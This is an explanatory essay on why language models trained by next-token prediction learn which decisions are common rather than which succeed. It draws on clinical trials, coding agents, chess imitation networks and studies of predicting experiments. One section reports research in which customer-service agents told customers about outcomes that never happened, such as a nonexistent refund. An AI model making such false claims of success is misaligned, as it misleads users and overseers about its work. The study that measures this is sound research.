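# Why language models trained on next-token likelihood do not track whether decisions succeeded

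## Next-token training, decisions and outcomes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing writing, piece by piece, and then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and operate software. People now use these models to make decisions or advise on them, and often nobody knows whether a decision turned out well until long after the model has finished writing.

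*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. While a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma) typed up a consultation, OpenAI's model GPT-4o read the notes and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a green, yellow or red signal. The officer could follow the advice or ignore it. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 to ask what had happened, and a panel of family physicians decided which of the reported events counted as treatment failures. The answers went into the trial's own forms, and the published methods describe no step that carried them back to GPT-4o. A patient who was still ill might have returned to the clinic, but GPT-4o would have received the notes from that visit only as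 new text in a new session.

The odds that expert reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the officer had the model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the model, but not significantly. Agweyu and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial therefore showed a clear improvement in how experts rated the plans, but not in whether patients recovered.

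When a coding agent (a language model whose outputs other software carries out as actions) submits a change and a maintainer merges it into the project, the session closes before anyone knows whether the code will need fixing. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed each added line of code in 182 open-source projects until a later change altered or removed it, or until their observation window closed. They sorted the later changes by purpose and compared agents' lines with people's lines up to 180 days after the merge. Both needed maintenance at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixing, was 46% higher for the agents' lines.

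### Pretraining, post-training, deployment

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines next-token prediction as estimating the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. After "The doctor prescribed", a model might put some probability on "a", some on "antibiotics" and a little on thousands of other tokens. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the connection strengths in its neural network that store what it has learned, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. The size of each adjustment depends on the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the true token shrinks.

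The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is more next-token prediction, now on selected examples such as demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score well more likely. Developers then deploy the model for people to use.

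*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained a recent model family. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more, from text that leaned towards long documents, reasoning and records of agents at work. The team then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning in five areas, including search and tool use. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update favoured whatever had succeeded. The team merged the copies into one model and finally fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

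About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. So pretraining a 2026 model only partly means imitating what people wrote. Whether people or software wrote the text, the training target is the next token in the file.

A language model's weights change during pretraining and post-training. In deployment they normally stay fixed, and new information reaches the model only through its context, the text available to it during a session. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in working products, calls this pattern "train-then-fix". When developers update a model, they run another round of training and then fix the new weights.

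One exception is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. As Behdin and colleagues describe, collecting new training data from a deployed model and deploying an updated one takes one and a half to two hours. The system learns from programmers' quick responses to its suggestions. Whether the accepted code was any good may take months to emerge, which is too late for a two-hour cycle.

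### Observations and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary for decisions comes from reinforcement learning. An action is what the agent does, which for a language model means a string of tokens that some program executes. An observation is what the environment sends back. In the text-adventure game used as an example in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the action might be "go south" and the observation "You are in front of a garden". A policy is the rule that turns the history so far into probabilities over actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(a | h), where a is the action and h is the history. A language model's next-token probabilities are already a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, with each token as a very small action. A reward is a number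 attached to an action or to a whole episode, and reinforcement learning tries to increase it.

Li and colleagues also give the environment a state, its actual condition, which the agent cannot read directly. The agent receives observations that depend on the state but may reveal very little of it. The outcome, whether the decision achieved its purpose, is a fact about the state. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) writes the outcome as Y, equal to 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not. It assigns Y to the whole episode because it makes little sense to call any single step correct or incorrect when a long task usually has many acceptable routes.

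Suppose an agent edits a file to fix a bug and the tool returns "file saved". This observation is true, but it shows only that the new text reached the disk. Whether the bug is gone depends on what the program does when it runs. Running the tests would give a better observation, though tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A merge is another observation, showing that a maintainer accepted the change.

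Agents sometimes mistake a correctly formatted result for a correct one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models, over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. The 58.8% figure probably overstates how often they detected the fault, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong.

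Sometimes the agent reports an outcome that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Among 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark, Advani counted 616 that ended with a false claim like this. He identified them by matching phrases in the agent's last message, and the resulting labels agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample. In the airline tasks, 45% of failures ended this way, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suspects that independent checking lowers the rate, but one such setting is too few to be sure.

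A reward can also fail to measure the outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward scores how much people would like the answer. A verifier's score is usually closer to the outcome because it comes from checking the result, but someone still has to decide what to check. A refund benchmark can compare two databases, but nobody has an equivalent program for checking whether a patient in Nairobi got better, so the trial had to follow up by telephone.

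### Judging a probability of success

Suppose an agent makes each decision with a stated estimate of how likely that decision is to succeed. These estimates can be good in one way and poor in another.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the decisions given a 70% chance succeed. Discrimination means that successes get higher estimates than failures do. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating. Of Advani's 9,876 benchmark runs, 8,146 succeeded, or about 82%. A forecaster who gave every run an 82% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which runs to inspect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success receives a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork, and the constant forecaster also gets 0.5.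 Advani also asked language-model judges to read the transcripts and separate false claims of success from real successes. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

A proper scoring rule grades probability estimates so that honest estimates get the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. If a fix has a 70% chance of working, an agent that says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one that says 1.0 has an expected score of 0.30. Without the squaring, the rule would train agents to exaggerate, because the expected difference would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1.0.

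Uncertainty can also be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that the right data would supply, such as whether a feverish child has malaria before anyone has done the test. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, such as the next toss of a fair coin, and more data does not reduce it. The distinction matters when an agent decides whether to gather information before acting, because a blood test may be worth its cost but studying the coin is not.

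A language model gives every token a probability, which measures how likely that token is to come next, not whether the decision is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) applies this distinction to whole answers, noting that a more probable answer is one the model is more likely to write, which does not establish that it is correct. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on how software should coordinate language models and tools, that a model can assign its next token a probability near 1 while it remains quite unclear whether the code will pass its tests. They add that a model can also spread its probability over many tokens when the answer is not in doubt, because there are many ways to phrase it.

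The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities for the next token match the true ones. Whether a decision succeeded is a separate event, which the loss does not measure.

### Observing and intervening

You can infer rain from seeing a passer-by's open umbrella, but not from opening your own. Suppose it rains 30% of the time, and a given passer-by has an umbrella up 90% of the time when it rains and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing that umbrella up raises the probability of rain from 30% to about 89%. If you put up your own, the probability stays at 30%, because your decision did not depend on the weather. Setting an action yourself in this way is called an intervention. The standard notation is P(rain | umbrella) for an umbrella you observe and P(rain | do(umbrella)) for one you open.

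In records of decisions, a choice can be associated with an outcome it did not cause. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so in the files a strong drug may go along with more deaths even if it saves lives. Learning that association helps predict the files, but someone choosing a drug needs to know what happens if this patient gets it. Random assignment is the cleanest way to find out, so Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned which clinical officers had the model. In Xia and Miller's study, people chose which jobs to hand to coding agents. The 46% figure therefore describes agents' code as it exists in those projects, and it does not show how the same changes would have fared if a person had written them.

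During pretraining, a language model is purely an observer, because the next token it reads is the one already in the file, whatever it predicts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that since the model cannot affect the distribution it learns, it has no incentive to model the consequences of its own outputs. When the model acts as an agent, its outputs become part of its context and can affect the world. They argue that post-training changes the incentive, since a model that produces its own responses can gain from recognising them as its own.

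### The question

Let h be the text in front of the model, a a decision, and Y its outcome. Pretraining fits the probability that text like h continues with a. Choosing well requires P(Y = 1 | h, do(a)), the probability of success if the model makes that decision in this context. Both probabilities are often high for the same decisions, because competent people mostly write down things that work. They diverge when a common decision is a poor one, or when the writer knew something that the text leaves out. The likelihood objective does not measure this divergence. Y enters the objective only when the document later reports the outcome, and then only as more tokens to predict.

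How far does training a model to predict recorded decisions also teach it whether they succeeded? *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* formally studies a related question about repeated games, which is when training on transcripts of play produces a player with low regret. Such a player does little worse over many rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight.

The claim in the title is about what the likelihood objective trains. Language models can still learn about outcomes, because a great deal of text reports how things turned out, and a base model learns from that text as it does from any other. A model deployed in 2026 has also had post-training, part of which may have involved acting in environments where a verifier checked the results, as it did for the largest K2-Horizon model. Whether such a model can predict which of its decisions will work has to be tested on the model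 itself.

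## What the likelihood objective rewards

Written out, the cross-entropy loss that pretraining reduces is

L = −E[ Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave that token after reading the earlier ones, and E averages over the training texts. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its token probabilities, as Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, set out, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A prescription that takes five tokens to write therefore has a single probability, and the same arithmetic applies to it as to one token.

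Suppose many documents contain the same context h, and let q(a | h) be the share of them in which the writer goes on to decision a. The average loss on that decision splits into two parts:

−Σₐ q(a | h) log p(a | h) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

The expected loss is H(q) + D(q ‖ p), where q is the writers' probabilities and p is the model's. The entropy H(q) = −Σₐ q log q measures how unpredictable the writers' choices are even to someone who knows q. Training can't reduce it, because it doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q log(q/p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers', and it can't be negative. Since ln u ≤ u − 1 for any positive u, −D = Σₐ q ln(p/q) ≤ Σₐ (p − q) = 0, with equality only if p = q for every decision. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the writers'. A real model has finite data and a finite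 network, so it only gets close.

At the minimum of the logarithmic loss, the model also reproduces the writers' disagreements. If a tenth of them choose B, the model chooses B a tenth of the time. This result doesn't depend on whether the writers' choices succeeded. Predicting from the past in this way is optimal on average under the logarithmic loss, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that this guarantee doesn't generally carry over to a system that uses the predictions to choose its own actions.

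### One set of notes, two worlds

Suppose 100 clinic notes about the same complaint each end with the prescription, before anybody knows whether the patient recovered. Ninety prescribe drug A and ten prescribe drug B. In world 1, A cures 40% of the patients who take it and B cures 70%. In world 2, the rates are swapped. Suppose also that the patients are alike, so the cure rates don't depend on who gets which drug, and that no other training text mentions how well the drugs work.

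The notes are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same model. Its lowest possible loss is the entropy of the prescriptions, −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

| | World 1 (A cures 40%, B 70%) | World 2 (A cures 70%, B 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss | 0.325 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Learned p(A) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cured if the model samples its choice | 43% | 67% |
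| Cured if it always picks the likeliest drug | 40% | 70% |
| Cured under the best policy | 70% | 70% |

The model copies the clinicians equally closely in both worlds, so it mostly prescribes the better drug in world 2, as they do, and the worse drug in world 1. A model that prescribed B nine times out of ten in world 1 would cure 67% of patients, but its loss on the notes would be 2.08 nats, more than six times the minimum, and further training on the notes would make it prescribe A more often.

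### Likelihood and reward gradients

Training takes small steps in the direction that improves the objective, so we can also compare the two objectives by the direction of their steps. The logit for A, z, is the raw score that the network converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A note that prescribes A pushes z up by 1 − p, and a note that prescribes B pushes it down by p. Averaged over the notes, the push is 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.9 − p.

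Suppose the clinic trained on cures instead. If r(A) and r(B) are the cure rates, the expected cure rate is p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B), and its slope in z is p(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B)). At p = 0.5, the likelihood gradient is +0.4 in both worlds, while the reward gradient is −0.075 in world 1 and +0.075 in world 2. So in world 1 the two objectives push z in opposite directions from the start. At p = 0.9, the likelihood gradient is 0 and training on the notes stops. The reward gradient is still +0.027 in world 2 and −0.027 in world 1, so in world 1 training on cures would still shift probability toward B.

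The usual method for following a reward gradient is the policy gradient. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, write it as climbing the average of

advantage(h, a) × log π(a | h)

where the advantage estimates how much better action a turns out than what the policy could expect in situation h. If you set the advantage to 1 every time, and take the actions from a file rather than from the policy's own attempts, you are doing likelihood training. Every recorded action then has the same weight. An unexpected prescription does move the network further than an expected one, since 1 − p is larger, but it moves it equally far whether the patient recovered or died. Even if the note goes on to report the death, the weight on the prescription is still 1.

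The policy gradient requires somebody to try the actions and observe the results, while the likelihood gradient can be computed from the training file alone. Miłosz and colleagues point out that once a policy's probability for an action reaches zero, the policy never takes that action again, so no later result can show that it would have succeeded.

### Predicting human chess moves

Chess is a good place to check this because websites record the moves and results of enormous numbers of games, and engines can estimate how good each move was. Players also have ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% of the points in their games.

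In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a family of chess networks called Maia to predict the move a human would play rather than the best move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, from 1100 to 1900. On new games in those bands, the Maia networks matched between 46% and 53% of the moves. Versions of the engine Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and versions of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%, although the strongest of them could easily beat any player in the data. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. When the researchers added a search through possible continuations, which gives engines much of their strength, Maia's accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points.

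Good moves and likely moves overlap a lot. The weakest Leela version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported never matched more than about 26% of human moves, while the strongest reached 46%. People are mostly trying to win, so a program that plays well will often predict their moves by accident, except where people reliably make mistakes.

The entropy term also appears in human move prediction. *Maia-2* (2024) notes that no model could predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, since even the same player may choose differently when facing a position twice. The highest accuracy so far is 57.1%, from Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. We can't tell from the accuracy alone how much of the remaining 43% is due to entropy and how much to the model's error.

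Monroe and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on games that Leela had played against itself. This network learned to imitate the choices of Leela's search instead of people's moves, and it plays far better than most humans without doing any search. So imitation can produce strong play when the imitated player is strong. Leela had learned from the results of its games which moves win, and the network learned this indirectly by imitating Leela's choices.

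Both networks have a separate output that predicts the result of the game, so choosing moves by probability can be compared directly with choosing them by predicted result. The network trained on Leela's games had a tournament rating of 2374 when it picked the move with the highest probability, and 2466 when it tried every legal move and picked the one with the best predicted result. The comparison slightly favors the second method, which takes about twenty times the computation. Still, the network had information about results that its move probabilities did not fully reflect.

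A model trained with a likelihood loss can learn about success if success is what it is trained to predict. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that was given a chess position and a legal move, and trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, instead of predicting which move somebody played. By choosing the move with the highest prediction, without search, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs.

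In human games, common moves differ from successful ones at every skill level tested. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained one network on 256 million positions to predict both the human move and the final result, given the players' ratings. In 500,000 positions from real games, they compared the move the person played with the move that had the best predicted result. The network then played out 64 games from each resulting position, imitating players at that rating. The move with the best predicted result won more often at all five ratings, which ranged from 800 to 2400.

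The same network chose the moves and played out the games, so its errors could have made its choices look better than they were. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also had 20 people play 600 games from positions selected because the network predicted a large gain. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the network's choice than after a typical human move. They also did better than after Stockfish's choice, probably because Stockfish assumes perfect play afterwards, which these players can't manage. Because of how the positions were selected, the human games confirm that such gains exist but don't show how common they are.

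### When a better fit makes play worse

The clearest recent case of the two objectives coming apart is in Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*. CHSM8 is a family of chess networks whose base model learned from about 1.07 billion human games between players rated at least 1800. Its loss covers only the moves. Game results mattered only when Badanin filtered the data, since he kept games that reached a proper finish. Against a version of Stockfish with limited strength, the base model rated 1837. After further training on games in which at least one player was rated 2200 or more, it rated 1890. (These ratings come from Stockfish's own scale, so they can't be compared with the players' Lichess ratings.)

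Badanin then fine-tuned that stronger network on individual players, including Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best in the world. The loss on Nakamura's unseen games fell from 3.039 to 2.862 nats, the largest improvement among the 14 players. Although fine-tuning made the network better at predicting a far stronger player, it made the network's own play worse, lowering its rating from 1890 to 1850.

This result comes from one player's network, and the other 13 fine-tuned networks showed no measurable loss of strength. Badanin's explanation is that closely fitting a particular style makes a network weaker against an engine. Another possibility is that many of Nakamura's moves only work if the player can calculate what comes next, which the network can't do. If so, the network had the same trouble with Nakamura's moves that the weaker players had with Stockfish's recommendations.

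Miłosz and colleagues took Leela's released chess network, which had learned to imitate a search, and trained it on the results of games against itself, rewarding wins, for about two thousand steps. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the winning move was already its second choice, so training often only had to swap the top two moves. The trained network still failed the puzzles where the original had given the winning move a probability below about 5%.

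The gains are small, but the model started out unusually strong because the search it had imitated was a product of training on results. A model that imitated weak players would presumably have more to gain. Miłosz and colleagues also tried training on puzzles alone, which improved puzzle-solving the most but lowered the model's rating in actual games by about 260 points.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

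A model trained on weak players' games can still play better than those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on written records of Lichess games, one character at a time, using only games by players below a maximum rating. The records contained no boards or ratings, and gave the result only at the end of each game. Two of the models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at around 1500.

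They managed this only when sampling at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most likely option almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model must sample at low temperature to beat its best demonstrator. If k demonstrators contribute equally to the data, the average of their k distributions minimises the loss. A model that samples from this average unchanged earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's reward.

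Always picking the likeliest option is like holding a vote in which the most popular option wins, even without a majority. For example, a hundred players might face a position with one good move and six bad ones. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the six mistakes at random, so each mistake gets 10%. A model that samples from the players' average plays the good move 40% of the time, as they do. A model that always picks the likeliest move plays the good move every time. It needs no label showing which move is good, because the players' errors are spread across six moves and no single mistake is as common as the good move.

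Measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by much more in a few positions. Players at this level often play sensibly for a while and then blunder, so removing a few blunders can raise a rating a lot.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the voting argument in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using errors they could control. They invented facts about fictional people and places and had simulated writers describe them, each wrong about a different random set. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, a small language model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts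 a single writer knew.

A model can also be more accurate than its sources without voting, if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a heart specialist and a skin specialist might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 40% in the other's. On an equal mix of questions from the two fields, each specialist would score 65%. If each writes nine tenths of the text in their own field, a model that samples from the learned probabilities would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that every demonstrator contributes equally on every question.

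Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They found that it can give high accuracy even when each writer knows very little, provided there are enough writers and they stick closely to their subjects. Here, competence affects who writes, which changes the probabilities the model learns. They also describe a case where nobody in the data knows the answer. One writer might know which town a person was born in and another which country that town is in, and a model that has learned both facts may be able to work out the person's country of birth.

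### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only if people make different errors. If chess players find the good move in a position 40% of the time but all make the same tempting blunder the other 60%, a model that picks the likeliest move will never play the good one, while a model that samples will play it 40% of the time. Abreu and colleagues don't expect voting to be enough in general, because non-experts often share misconceptions.

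Zhang and colleagues' third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. In support, they found that moves in common positions were less varied in the data with the higher rating limit. This evidence is thin because it comes from only three datasets and from positions reached in at least a hundred games, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The researchers also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas its demonstrators lacked.

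In the clinic example, always choosing the likeliest option raises the cure rate from 67% to 70% in world 2, where most clinicians prescribe the better drug. In world 1, where most prescribe the worse one, it lowers the rate from 43% to 40%. The likeliest option is the drug prescribed most often, and B accounts for only a tenth of prescriptions, however many patients it cures. Training on another million notes like these would make the model's estimate of A's share, 0.9, more precise, but the model would still prescribe A.

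## What human text records about outcomes

The clinic notes in the last example stopped at the prescription, but many documents also report what happened next. Trial reports give cure rates, engineers write post-mortems of failed launches, test logs end in "passed" or "failed", and newspapers print the scores. A model trained on these documents has to predict the results too. In one respect this is harder than writing them, because the writer of a results section only had to copy the results down, while the model has to predict them from the methods. If so, a model that keeps improving at predicting text must also be improving at predicting outcomes.

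This objection is partly right. If each clinic note had a last line recording whether the patient recovered, the loss would gain a term, −log p(Y | h, a), and in world 1, where B was the better drug, the model would learn both drugs' cure rates. It would still mostly prescribe A, as the clinicians did, but anyone could find out that B worked better by having the model complete the last line for each drug.

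*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the record of an agent at work as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on. Predicting each action from the history trains a policy, π(a | h), and predicting each observation trains a model of consequences, p(o | h, a). One network can learn both from the same next-token loss. Zhu adds that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

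The training loss can also give outcomes very little weight. Suppose a model's loss on a 2,000-token trial report averages 2 nats per token, or 4,000 nats in total. If the trial was equally likely to succeed or fail, predicting the result perfectly would reduce that total by 0.69 nats, or less than 0.02%. Slightly better predictions of the phrasing would reduce it more. Models may well still learn to predict results, because training on trillions of tokens can pick up small reductions in loss.

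### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). In his view, people have a model of the world, and language models mimic people. He also said that language models have no ground truth because nothing in their setup defines the right thing to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever gets reward.

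Patel replied that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but he didn't consider the answer a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not change if something else happened. Patel then asked whether next-token training does exactly this, since the model predicts what comes next and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that "the next token is what they should say," not what the world gives back in response.

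Patel seems right about the objective. In a test log, the tokens after a command are the computer's output, so they record the command's actual result, and a bad prediction of them during pretraining changes the weights. Sutton's description fits the prescription in a clinic note much better than it fits the line about recovery. His point about surprise holds for models in use, whose weights normally stay fixed. He also has a point that the actions are not the model's own. Other people chose every command in the log for their own reasons, and the log doesn't show what would have followed a command the model chose.

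After a few weeks of reflection, Patel concedes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that nobody specifically trains language models to model how their own actions will affect the world. He regards the argument over whether they have a "world model" as mostly semantic, and cares more about whether a model of people helps a system start learning from real results. He thinks it plainly does, because reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could not have done so without starting from human text. This is a good argument for pretraining as a first step, but it doesn't show that pretraining by itself teaches which decisions succeed. Sutton had already set mathematics aside in the interview, arguing that its consequences can be computed while those in the physical world have to be learned.

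In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. His complaint there is about quantity, since the world is massively bigger than everything people have stored on the internet. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how far a model can generalise from what people have written down.

### Predicting the results of experiments

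Randomised experiments are a good way to test whether a language model can predict outcomes. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond in each condition and took the difference between conditions as its predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and were as accurate as human forecasters' predictions or more so.

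*Nature* has since published a larger version of the study. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results it had been trained on. But the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. GPT-4's ranking is still useful for choosing which of two messages will persuade more people. But if a campaign must move 3% of the audience to pay for itself, and the model predicts 4% when the true figure is 2%, running the campaign will lose money. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

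Models also predict outcomes fairly well outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with weaker performance on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which models predicted neuroscience results better than human experts did. These results are hard to explain as imitation of survey respondents.

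Cui and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Decisions often depend on interactions. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a drug will help a patient with a particular history, and the drug's average effect can be a poor guide to that.

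*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups. The human benchmark was a set of foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, deliberated as equals, or advised a leader who made the final choice. One task tested whether people take more risks when an epidemic policy is framed in terms of lives lost. GPT-4o, simulating participants from real participants' survey profiles, reproduced the human finding in all three individual experiments and the direction of the effect in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five of six about 11% of the time, so the group result is only suggestive. The human experiments were also published in 2022, early enough that GPT-4o's training data could have included reports of them.

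In nearly all of these studies except the one on neuroscience, the outcome is something a person says or chooses. Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens mostly disappears here, because the outcome of a survey experiment is people's answers. The Decoder reports a study by Binz and colleagues in which base models predicted human participants' answers better than their post-trained versions did, across three model families and every size tested. We would expect this result if pretraining largely trains models to predict people.

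*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared the predictions of three language models with data from an experiment on 11 ways of changing people's attitudes and behaviour on climate change. The experiment had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li and Ji gave the models each participant's profile and asked them to predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and pro-environmental action. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, hardly worse than simple regressions fitted to human data. Their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

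The largest errors were in predicting action. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 among the participants GPT-4o-mini simulated. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the interventions to argue the opposite way. The predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, while the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. The model seems to have predicted people's actions partly from their stated beliefs. That can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model to weaken the link between belief and action improved its predictions for one intervention and worsened them for another.

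Li and Ji then tried to improve the simulations as most users would, by choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers. That prompt, which showed the model examples of similar respondents, raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effects on action from 8.4 points to 44.2. As with the chess network fine-tuned on Nakamura, a better fit to what people did came with worse performance on something else that mattered. All three models were small and cheap, well behind the best of 2026, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from real responses. Stronger models may do better on behaviour, but matching individual answers more closely would not be evidence that they do.

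### Medical histories as token sequences

Experiments are a small and unusually careful part of what people write. Medical histories are a more ordinary kind of record, and a model trained on them, Delphi-2M, comes closest to an ideal case for the objection. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) describes how it was built by modifying the architecture of a language model. Nearly all of its tokens are diagnoses, each with the age at which the person first received it, and one token is death. Given a medical history, the model predicts which token comes next and when, so the next token is itself an outcome.

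Likelihood training can teach a model to predict outcomes when the data consist of outcomes. Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, ranked people by their risk of the next diagnosis with an average AUROC of 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. Its predicted rates closely matched the number of cases. It did about as well as doctors' risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood test for diabetes. On Danish records, without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.67.

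The sequences used to train Delphi-2M contain no treatments, so the model can estimate who is likely to have a heart attack but not which drug would prevent one. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading its predictions as evidence of causes that a doctor could act on.

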